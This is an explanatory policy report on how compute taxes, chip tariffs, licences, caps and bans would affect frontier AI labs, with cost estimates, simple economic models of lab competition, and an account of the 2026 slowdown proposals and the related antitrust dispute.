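# Taxing, licensing or banning frontier AI training: how each falls on the labs

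## What can a government tax, license or forbid?

Frontier AI training means making general-purpose AI models at the largest scale of the day. A few companies do it, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, and each of these labs runs very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months to make one model. A government that wants less of this training, or wants it slower or only under conditions, has four main options. It can tax computing, put a tariff on the chips, require a licence, or ban training runs above a certain size.

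### How a lab uses its computing

Developing a model starts with a long series of experiments. Researchers train small models to find out which designs and data work, generate artificial training data, and do practice runs at growing scale to prepare for the final one. Labs often call these practice runs "derisking runs", a term also used by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. In the final run, the training algorithm processes an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts that data well.

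The lab then post-trains the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and putting it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the better attempts. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) described this stage as typically much cheaper than the training before it, but the paper came out before labs began to scale up reinforcement learning in earnest. The last use is inference, which means running the finished model for customers or inside the lab.

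The final training run, which is what people usually mean by the cost of training, accounts for a small part of a lab's spending on R&D compute (all the computing used to develop models). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that the final runs of released models, including post-training, accounted for 9.6% of it. For two much smaller Chinese companies, the paper uses stock-market filings and finds shares of 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share, for example, falls to about 12% if one family of its models is excluded. The percentages also measure spending, and the final run's share of the operations performed is probably larger because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final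 run does.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference. If final training runs took the same share of R&D computing as in 2024, they made up roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's spending on computing. A tax on "compute" would therefore fall on far more money than a tax on "training runs", even when politicians use the two phrases interchangeably.

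### What a run costs

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed). A standard approximation for language models is six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and about 33 trillion tokens of data therefore needs roughly 10^26 FLOP. The size can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and their utilisation, which is the share of top speed they actually reached.

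The hardware count also gives the price. Denain and Wu use this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price of one chip for one hour

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual 16-bit precision. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main part of training on a variant of the chip with slower connections, so a good H100 cluster probably belongs near the top of that range. Completed rentals of H100s from specialised cloud companies averaged $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

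| Size of run | H100-hours at 35% utilisation | Cost at 35% utilisation | Cost at 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 million | $22 million | $51 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 80 million | $220 million | $510 million |
| 10^27 FLOP | 800 million | $2.2 billion | $5.1 billion |

At the higher utilisation, 100,000 H100s would finish the 10^26 run in about 33 days.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, at which the cheaper 10^26 run costs about $280 million. Prices also change quickly: SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) recorded a rise in one-year H100 contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the newer B200 chip have risen 120% since January. Labs mostly sign four- or five-year contracts at negotiated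 prices that are not publicly listed. Training at 8-bit precision would cut the cost by about a third at the same utilisation, while reinforcement learning raises it by using chips less efficiently. The table also covers only the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than nine dollars on other R&D computing for every dollar it spent on final runs.

### The four instruments

A compute tax is any tax whose amount depends on how much computing someone buys or uses. Like fuel duty, which drivers pay by the litre, it sets no limit on use. A government could tax chips, a data centre's electricity, the tokens by which AI companies meter their models' output, or the FLOP in a training run. A threshold tax would exempt small training runs, much as Britain's soft drinks levy exempts drinks with less than five grams of sugar per 100 millilitres. Unlike the levy, it would charge a large run only for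 the compute above the threshold.

A chip tariff is a tax on imported AI chips or on the equipment that contains them. When the United States put a 25% tariff on imported steel in 2018, manufacturers that bought foreign steel paid more, whatever they planned to build. A chip tariff likewise applies to a server whether it will train a frontier model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top labs. A tariff therefore reaches many buyers who will never train anything near the frontier.

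A licence is permission that a lab must obtain before a training run or a release. The regulator grants it if the lab meets stated conditions. Under medicine licensing, for example, a drug company can spend what it likes on a compound but can't sell it until the regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. The lab may have to pay a fee, but the main burden is meeting the conditions and waiting for a decision.

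A ban forbids training above a stated size or capability, and a lab cannot pay for an exemption. In 1992, the European Community similarly banned its vessels from using drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres. A related measure, the cap, works more like a fishing quota. It limits how much compute a lab may use for some purpose over a period, and the lab decides how to use the allowance.

These instruments apply at different points between the chip factory and the customer. The chips cross a border, go into a data centre, run a lab's experiments and training, and then run the finished model for customers. The lab and the owner of the chips are often different companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips.

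| Point in the chain | What a government can do there | What it has trouble telling apart |
|---|---|---|
| Border | Chip tariff | Labs from all other buyers; training from inference |
| Data centre | Tax on chips or electricity; licence to use a large cluster | Training from inference, unless the operator reports what its customers run |
| Lab | Tax on training FLOP; licence before a run; cap; ban | Final runs from experiments, unless the lab's records are good |
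| Sale to customers | Tax on tokens; licence before release | Models that took a frontier run from models that did not |

A rule on chips is easy to apply, but it affects nearly everyone who uses them. A rule on labs can single out large training runs, but the government then has to trust or check each lab's account of what its chips were doing.

### Why computing is the usual handle

A government could in principle try to restrict the computing power, data, algorithms or skilled people that an AI model needs. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for preferring to restrict computing power. Large-scale computing is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same processing power at once. It is quantifiable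 in chips, hours and operations. Finally, few firms supply it, and one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

Algorithms and data have none of these advantages. Once someone publishes them, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state can do to control it.

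The case has weak spots, and they matter more for some instruments than for others. A satellite can find a data centre but can't see whether the chips inside are training a model or serving one, and that is exactly the distinction a tax on training needs. Excludability also leaks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reads as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. (Outsiders could at least spot the gap. Nobody could do that with a copied algorithm.)

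A deeper problem is that FLOP measure the computation used in training, which is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and a cheap addition after training can substantially change a model's abilities. A new model also doesn't always need a larger training run than the last. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI scaled up training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which broke the pattern. Compute is still the best available basis for a rule that has to apply before a model exists, because there is nothing yet to test.

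### Why the question became practical in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, so that the option exists if people need it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

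By September the heads of the labs were going further. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei published a plan for slower progress after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk also said that development should slow. Amodei ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, testing before release, a "speed limit" on models that improve themselves, and a substantial limit on the overall pace, or even a pause. His list does not include a tax, but in this report's terms the testing resembles a licence, the speed limit is closest to a cap, and a pause is a ban.

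Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that under the plan a handful of powerful companies from one country would agree on the limits for everyone. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks the necessary cooperation between countries is currently highly unrealistic. President Trump has pushed back against a slowdown.

In May, PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) described the compute tax as moving into mainstream economic debate in the United States because of fear for jobs. By late June the proposals ranged from an excise on data centres' energy to a levy on tokens. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that their sponsors wanted to fund health care, apprenticeships and support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who called the push to tax the companies "not bad", also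 wanted to protect towns with data centres from higher electricity rates. The proposals were not meant to slow frontier training. Senator Mike Rounds opposes such taxes because, he said, they would slow AI down and send it elsewhere.

### A tax for revenue and a tax for restraint

A tax meant to raise money works best on a broad base at a low rate, and the treasury wants the taxed activity to continue. A tax meant to slow training needs a narrow base and a rate high enough to change a lab's plans. If it works, the base shrinks and revenue falls.

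OpenAI's own figures show how much the two designs differ. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A 5% tax on all that compute would raise $2.5 billion and make every use of a chip 5% more expensive. H100 rents changed by more than that in the spring. If final runs still take about a twentieth of the total, they cost OpenAI about $2.4 billion, and raising the same $2.5 billion from them alone would take a tax of roughly 100%. That would double the price of a final run without changing the price of serving customers, at least until OpenAI made its final runs smaller.

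The objections also depend on the tax's design. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, told the Wall Street Journal that more expensive computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. This is a strong objection to a tax on all chips or all electricity, but a much weaker one to a tax that starts at 10^26 FLOP. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford would rather correct a tax system that already favours machines over employees. That may well be the better answer to lost jobs, but it would have no particular effect on frontier training. A token tax has the same limitation because it falls on inference, so it can affect a training run only by making the finished model less profitable to sell.

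## How does a lab respond to a tax, and how to a ban?

A lab that pays a tax can still choose a training run of any size it is willing to pay for. It compares what a bigger model would earn with the cost of compute, including the tax. A ban prohibits training runs above a set size, so it doesn't affect a lab that planned a smaller one. Two small economic models, which use invented round numbers, illustrate how far the responses differ.

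### Two labs choose the size of a run

Suppose that compute costs $100 million per 10^26 FLOP, less than half its cost at autumn 2026 rental prices. Suppose also that each doubling of a training run's compute adds a fixed sum to what the finished model earns. That sum is $693 million for Lab A, a market leader with many customers, and $69.3 million for Lab B, a much smaller company.

When each doubling of compute brings the same gain, each extra unit of compute is worth slightly less than the one before. Going from 9 × 10^26 to 10 × 10^26 FLOP earns Lab A an extra $105 million and costs $100 million. The next 10^26 FLOP would also cost $100 million but earn only $95 million, so Lab A trains at 10^27 FLOP.

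The exact rule comes from setting the gain from a tiny increase in size equal to its cost. A tiny increase adds earnings at a rate of the gain per doubling divided by 0.693 times the current size (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). This gives:

Best size = gain per doubling ÷ (0.693 × price of compute)

For Lab A, that is 693 ÷ (0.693 × 100) = 10 units of 10^26 FLOP, or 10^27 FLOP, which costs $1 billion. For Lab B, it is one unit, or 10^26 FLOP, which costs $100 million.

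Now the government puts a flat 100% tax on training compute. The price in the formula doubles, so both labs spend as much as before and get half the compute. Lab A trains at 5 × 10^26 and pays $500 million for compute and $500 million in tax. Lab B trains at 5 × 10^25 and pays $50 million for compute and $50 million in tax.

If the government instead bans runs above 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Lab A does a run of the same size as under the tax, but the government collects nothing. Lab B keeps training at 10^26 FLOP.

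| | No rule | 100% tax | Ban above 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's run | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Lab A's tax bill | – | $500 million | – |
| Change in Lab A's profit | – | −$693 million | −$193 million |
| Lab B's run | 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Lab B's tax bill | – | $50 million | – |
| Change in Lab B's profit | – | −$69 million | none |
| Lab A's run if its gain per doubling triples | 3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 |

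Halving its training run reduces Lab A's earnings by $693 million, the value of one doubling. Under the tax, the lab still spends $1 billion, so its profit also falls by $693 million. Under the ban, it saves $500 million on compute, so its profit falls by only $193 million. Both labs would therefore choose the ban, and only the treasury would choose the tax.

The $500 million difference between the two outcomes for Lab A goes to the government, which can spend it, so the country doesn't lose that money. The other $193 million is lost under either rule. That figure leaves out everything that doesn't appear in the lab's accounts, including any danger that the smaller run avoids and benefits to other people. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that other companies may learn from one lab's training and that users find applications nobody planned.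 If so, the loss from smaller runs is larger than $193 million, and the right policy could even be a subsidy instead of a tax. But Albrecht doubts that anyone understands these side effects well enough to set a subsidy that works.

### What happens when the market grows

When bigger models become more valuable, the tax lets a lab train at a larger scale, but the ban still limits the size of its runs. If Lab A's gain per doubling triples to about $2.1 billion, it trains at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP under the tax, 50% more than before the tax existed. Under the ban, it stays at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

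The tax still halves Lab A's training run, but the untaxed run would now be 3 × 10^27, so the taxed run is 1.5 × 10^27. To keep Lab A at 5 × 10^26, a government would have to raise the rate from 100% to 500%. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that because labs become willing to pay more over time, a tax relieves some of the pressure that builds up under a fixed limit, but also restrains labs less.

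Lab A's own preference also changes, from the ban to the tax. After the tripling, the tax reduces its profit by about $2.1 billion and the ban by about $2.9 billion. The ban cost Lab A less than the tax when it took away one doubling, but now it takes away more than two and a half. In this example, the two rules cost Lab A the same when its gain per doubling has slightly more than doubled. A lab that expects fast growth might well prefer a tax from the start.

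If each doubling of compute brings the same gain, a lab spends the same total whatever compute costs, so a 100% tax halves its run. A lab that would lose all its customers if its model fell behind would pay the tax and hardly shrink its run. A lab that could sell a slightly smaller model nearly as well would cut its run by more than half. How large a tax a government would need depends on which of these cases real labs most resemble.

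Labs can also respond by changing what they do with their chips. Albrecht expects companies to relabel their compute if the law defines the taxed kind narrowly. A lab can also obey a limit on run size and spend the money it saves on experiments, as Lab A could with the $500 million it has left over under the ban. Felipecalerof points out that most better algorithms come from experiments rather than final runs. A limit on run size doesn't directly restrict that work, though it may slow it, since some methods only show their value at scale. Reasoning models, for example, wouldn't have worked at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, however many experiments researchers had run. Felipecalerof would therefore cap a company's total R&D compute and tax the range just below that cap. He would keep a limit on single runs as a backstop, because one huge run is harder to disguise than many small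 experiments.

### Two labs race for a prize

The first model treats each lab as if it were alone. In practice, part of what a bigger run earns for one lab comes out of another lab's sales. Economists often describe this kind of race with a model by Gordon Tullock, who studied how companies spend money to win favours from governments. In a Tullock contest, each competitor's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. For two labs that compete with compute:

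Lab 1's chance = Lab 1's compute ÷ (Lab 1's compute + Lab 2's compute)

Lab 1's expected profit = Lab 1's chance × prize − Lab 1's spending

It works like a raffle in which a lab can always buy more tickets, but every ticket makes the rival's tickets worth less.

Let the prize be $8 billion. If both labs spend $2 billion, each has an even chance, which is worth $4 billion, and each expects a profit of $2 billion. Neither can do better by changing its own spending. At $2.5 billion, a lab would raise its chance to 56%, but its expected profit would slip to $1.94 billion. At $1.5 billion, the profit would be $1.93 billion. The general result for two equal labs is that each spends a quarter of the prize. (An extra dollar raises a lab's expected winnings by the prize times the rival's spending, divided by the square of total spending. With equal spending, that comes to exactly one dollar when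 each lab spends a quarter of the prize.)

Under a 100% tax on both labs, each still puts $2 billion into the race, but $1 billion of that goes to the government, so each buys half as much compute as before. The odds are still even, and each lab still expects $2 billion. The government collects $2 billion from the two labs that they would otherwise have spent on outbidding each other.

Now suppose the government caps each lab at the compute it would have bought under the tax. Each lab spends $1 billion, still has an even chance of winning, and expects $3 billion. Both would like to buy more, because at this level an extra dollar of compute would add two dollars to a lab's expected winnings.

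Compared with an unregulated race, imposing the same tax on both labs leaves them no worse off, while imposing the same limit makes each $1 billion better off. Rival labs may therefore prefer the limit to the tax, even though both rules produce training runs of the same size.

The two labs can't easily limit their spending by themselves and need someone to enforce the limit. If one lab cuts its spending to $1 billion while the other stays at $2 billion, its chance of winning drops to a third and its expected profit falls to $1.67 billion. If both promise to spend $1 billion, either lab's best response is to break the promise and secretly spend $1.83 billion. If one does, it expects a profit of $3.34 billion and the honest lab expects $1.83 billion, which is less than either would have expected without a promise.

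In this model, a lab that fears its own technology and a lab that only wants money would both ask for a limit on all labs, so a lab's support for a slowdown is poor evidence of its motives.

Some people in the industry think that real labs would gain in this way. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov of Savvi AI argues that training costs billions while most business customers don't use the newest models. She says the labs would make more money by selling the models they already have, which matters when they are preparing to sell shares to the public. This is her informed opinion rather than a measurement, but the saving she describes is the same as the one in the model.

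### What carries the result

The most important assumption here is that the prize is fixed. The two labs share $8 billion however little they train, so in the model they would welcome a cap of nearly zero. Real customers pay more for better models, so a slowdown could shrink the prize. Each lab under the cap would then expect half of the new prize minus $1 billion. That is more than the $2 billion it expects from racing only while the prize stays above $6 billion, so the labs would rather keep racing if slower progress shrank the market by more than a quarter. The first model makes the opposite assumption, that everything a larger run earns is new money. Frontier labs are somewhere between the two, and where they are determines whether a common limit helps or hurts them.

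The labs' preference for a cap over a tax holds more generally. Whatever the prize is, if both rules lead to the same amount of compute, the prize and the odds of winning it are the same, and the only difference is the tax bill. A government could remove that difference by paying each lab back a fixed $1 billion, regardless of how much compute it bought.

Every competitor also has to be under the rule. Add a third lab, as good as the other two but beyond the government's reach. Without any rule, each of the three spends about $1.8 billion and expects a profit of about $0.9 billion. When the government taxes two of them at 100%, their expected profits drop to about $0.3 billion each, while the outsider's rises to $2.9 billion. With a cap at half their former compute, the two labs expect about $1 billion each and the outsider $2.2 billion. The tax is harmless only when it falls on everyone.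 (The same numbers hint at what a lab could gain by moving abroad.)

The cap must also cover the other ways the labs compete. Otherwise, they will spend some of the saved $1 billion poaching researchers or buying advertising.

The last assumption, that the two labs are equal, is the one that matters for the arguments of 2026. Suppose the prize is worth $8 billion to a leader, which can sell a new model to its existing customers, but only $4 billion to a follower. Without a rule, the leader spends $1.78 billion and the follower $0.89 billion.

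| | Leader's chance | Leader's expected profit | Follower's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 67% | $3.56 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 100% tax on both | 67% | $3.56 billion | $0.44 billion |
| One cap for both, at half the leader's compute | 50% | $3.11 billion | $1.11 billion |
| Each lab cut to half its own compute | 67% | $4.44 billion | $0.89 billion |

"A common limit" can mean a single ceiling for both labs or a requirement that each lab halve its own compute. A single ceiling hurts the leader and more than doubles the follower's profit. If each lab halves its compute, the leader keeps its advantage and makes more money than under any other rule.

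### Leaders and followers

In the first model, a ceiling also closes the gap between the labs. Under the flat tax, Lab A's run remains ten times the size of Lab B's. The ban cuts the ratio to five, and Lab B can keep growing. Once Lab B's gain per doubling has risen fivefold, its run matches Lab A's at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the tax, the same growth would have brought Lab B's run to only half the size of Lab A's.

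A tax can hurt followers more than calculated here, because the formula is based on the assumption that every lab can raise the money for any profitable run. Rich labs nearly can. OpenAI, for example, could probably pay a 100% tax on its final runs and keep every run at its planned size by increasing its compute budget by about 5%. But a small lab whose investors won't put in more money has to train a smaller model. A threshold tax would spare such a lab until it grew.

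A fixed ceiling also gets cheaper for followers to reach every year, as chips and methods improve. Felipecalerof notes that limits on each company's compute would constrain only the leaders and let more followers catch up, and regards this as worse for some kinds of risk. If a model at the ceiling is capable enough to be dangerous, ten companies with such a model are harder to supervise than three. A company cap also gives the leader a reason to split into several companies, so a regulator would have to add up the compute of related firms.

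Convergence is good for competition but possibly bad for safety, because it helps more companies build frontier models. That offers little reassurance to anyone who wants a ban because those models are dangerous.

### Would a freeze entrench the incumbents?

When the heads of the leading labs called in September 2026 for slower development, smaller companies complained that a slowdown would keep the leaders in front. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a lab backed by the United Arab Emirates that he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he argues that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, fears that locked-out rivals would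 have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution.

Bellamy is right about a freeze that stops every company at its current level. Such a freeze resembles the bottom row of the table, in which the leader keeps its odds and saves money. But his complaint doesn't apply to a ceiling at today's frontier, because his institute could keep training until it reached the ceiling, while OpenAI and Anthropic could go no further. Minyang Jiang, chief strategy officer of the lender Credibly, made roughly this point to PYMNTS when she said that labs that pull back lose ground to those that keep going.

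Frosst's version holds up better when the design changes. Under a ceiling on training runs, the leaders keep their customers, their chips for experiments and their access to investors, and they may have more money to spend on sales. Followers would catch up in the size of their runs but could still lose the market.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies such as Anthropic could afford the independent testing that Amodei wants the law to require, and that restrictions on open models would remove cheaper competitors. This objection applies more to licences than to taxes or size limits. A $10 million testing bill, for example, would double the cost of a $10 million training run but add only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run.

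Anthropic says its proposals exempt small companies. A post on X, archived by The Code and written from Anthropic's side, claims that the company tries to make proposals that slow the frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. It cites two California bills with size exemptions: SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and SB 1047, about which it was ambivalent. Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

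Those thresholds are a good answer to the worry about testing costs, though a company trying to overtake the leaders would outgrow the exemption on the way. The thresholds don't settle the argument about a freeze, but the draft bill wouldn't impose one. It would require tests, reports and outside reviews, and the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a grave near-term risk.

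Critics outside the United States express the same suspicion in national terms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their case. They claim that the four companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his plan and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They argue that slower progress harms them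 by making their subscriptions worth less than they would have been under competition.

The complaint also uses the labs' July letter as evidence, because it referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In the contest model, that pressure is the drop from $2 billion to $1.67 billion for a lab that cuts back alone. The signatories cited the pressure as a reason to ask for government help, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as an early sign of coordination.

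The plaintiffs object only to an agreement among competitors. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption from antitrust law. According to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". On this theory, the labs could lawfully follow a cap imposed by Congress but could not agree on the same cap among themselves.

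The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. In November, the judge refused to let SpaceXAI split off, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That decision did not address whether the companies broke the law. The plaintiffs will presumably have to show that four public statements of support amount to an agreement, and that the agreement made a product worse.

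### The argument over an exemption

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate talks between the labs or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that some senators tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

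The competition authorities weren't keen either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their responses. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the same division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

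These answers are easier to accept for some kinds of cooperation than for others. In 2014, the two authorities stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Labs that tell each other about a dangerous flaw in a model are doing something similar. An agreement about how much to spend on training, or when to release a model, is much closer to an agreement to limit output, which the 2014 statement doesn't cover. A mutual cap on training compute, which has the highest payoff in the contest model, is the kind of cooperation that current law is least likely to protect.

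Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One contributor to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the National Society of Professional Engineers case (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. That contributor concluded that courts arguably can't weigh safety against lost competition. A third thought that explicit coordination did need an exemption or guidance. Guidance would give the labs only limited protection, since it governs what the authorities choose to enforce and can't stop a private suit like the subscribers' one.

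Other critics propose different terms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that labs seeking legal protection to cooperate on security should have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. (Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips.) Followers could build on these models while the leaders cooperate, which meets part of Frosst's complaint. The releases would also spread capable models more widely, so the risk tests would matter a lot.

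A limit enacted by Congress would avoid the subscribers' objection, but it would still be open to Ferguson's suspicion that regulation protects the companies that ask for it. In the contest model, a cap gives the labs a windfall because they keep money that the government would collect under a common tax.

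## How large would a tax have to be, and how long would it work?

In the two-lab example, a 100% tax halves the size of every training run. But the largest runs grow every year, so the tax only delays when a lab reaches a given size. A formula converts the tax rate into months of delay.

### From a tax rate to months

Suppose the largest runs would grow by a factor of g each year without a tax. A tax at rate t multiplies the price of compute by 1 + t, so a 100% tax (t = 1) doubles it. The tax divides the size of a run by (1 + t)^ε, where ε is the lab's price elasticity of demand for compute. A 100% tax therefore halves the run if ε is 1 and shrinks it by about 30% if ε is 0.5. If ε is 0, the lab pays the tax and keeps the run the same size.

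The delay, d years, is the time that growth needs to make up for the cut. In that time growth multiplies run size by g^d, so g^d has to equal (1 + t)^ε. Taking logarithms gives:

Delay in years = ε × ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(g)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With ε at 1, a 100% tax therefore delays a run of any given size by 0.69 ÷ 1.61 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months. A tax nine times as high, at 900%, makes compute ten times as expensive and delays the run by about 17 months, a little more than three times as long.

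A tax delays a given level of ability by less than it delays a given amount of training compute, because methods improve while the lab waits. If training compute grows 5 times a year and better methods triple the value of each FLOP every year, "effective" compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, and a 100% tax delays a model of given ability by about 3 months.

Tripling may be too low an estimate of the yearly gain from better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at two to six times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' scores on many tests with their training compute, gives a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. A sixfold gain raises g to 30 and cuts the delay to about two and a half months.

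The growth rate of training runs is better known. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year, so the first answer varies only from 4.6 to 6 months. But that growth may not last. Part of it came from training for longer, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, labs would reach that limit around 2027. They could then keep up the growth by adding chips faster, but only for a time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they can't grow faster than the chip industry, whose quarterly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year.

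Limits on funding could slow the labs sooner. Peterson (2026) calculates in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* that OpenAI's valuation of March 2026 requires revenue to grow by 49% a year for a decade, if investors want a 15% return and a quarter of revenue eventually becomes free cash flow. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If they grew only as fast as that revenue, and the computing power a dollar buys kept growing by 49% a year, the computing power used in training runs would grow about 2.2-fold a year even without a tax.

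| Yearly growth | 100% tax, ε = 0.5 | 100% tax, ε = 1 | 100% tax, ε = 2 | 900% tax, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x (runs grow only as fast as chip sales) | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 5x (run size on the current trend) | 2.6 months | 5 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 15x (current trend, methods improve 3x) | 1.5 months | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 30x (current trend, methods improve 6x) | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 5 months | 8 months |

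### Does a tax also slow the methods?

The bottom two rows assume that methods improve as fast under the tax as without it. That is roughly right for a tax on final runs, but a tax on all R&D compute would probably slow the improvement, since researchers need chips for experiments.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the other extreme and assume that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. Under that assumption, a lab that pays a constant tax on all its R&D compute eventually ends up about five months behind where it would have been without the tax, in both methods and run size. The delay in ability then goes back up from three months to five.

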